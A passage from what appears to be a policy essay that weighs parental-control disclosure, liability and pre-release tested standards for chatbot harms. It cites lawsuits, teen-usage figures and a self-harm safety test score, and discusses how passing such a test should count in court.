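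| Suzanne Adams | Suits pending by both estates | No benefit, since she never used ChatGPT | A test for delusional replies might have caught the problem |
| Tumbler Ridge victims | Suits pending | Little benefit | A reporting rule would matter more than a test of replies |

Disclosure with parental controls is the cheapest option and the least intrusive for companies, but it does nothing for most adults and depends on parents knowing they need it. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), given to the Senate on behalf of Common Sense Media, reports that seven in ten teenagers use AI chatbots and only 37% of their parents know. At those rates, only about 26 in 100 teenagers use chatbots and have parents who could think to turn on the controls. Even Ambrose, who favors parental controls, says most people ignore warning labels.

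Liability covers adults and harms that nobody predicted, such as a chatbot's advice on bromide, but only after the injury.

Of the three options, only tested standards are designed to stop a dangerous product before release. GPT-4o scored 73.5% for safe replies in OpenAI's multi-turn self-harm test, so it would have failed a standard that required 95%. This comparison relies on hindsight. OpenAI published that score more than a year after GPT-4o's launch, and a regulator in early 2024 might not have thought to require the test. Standards will also miss new dangers, so lawmakers should keep liability too.

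They would then have to decide what passing the test means in court. If passing gave an operator complete immunity, Wan's parents could lose their claim because ChatGPT had passed a test about suicide. If passing had no effect in court, operators would have less reason to do more than the minimum needed to avoid a fine. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not proof of it. For chatbots, passing should count as evidence only for the kind of failure tested and the version that passed.
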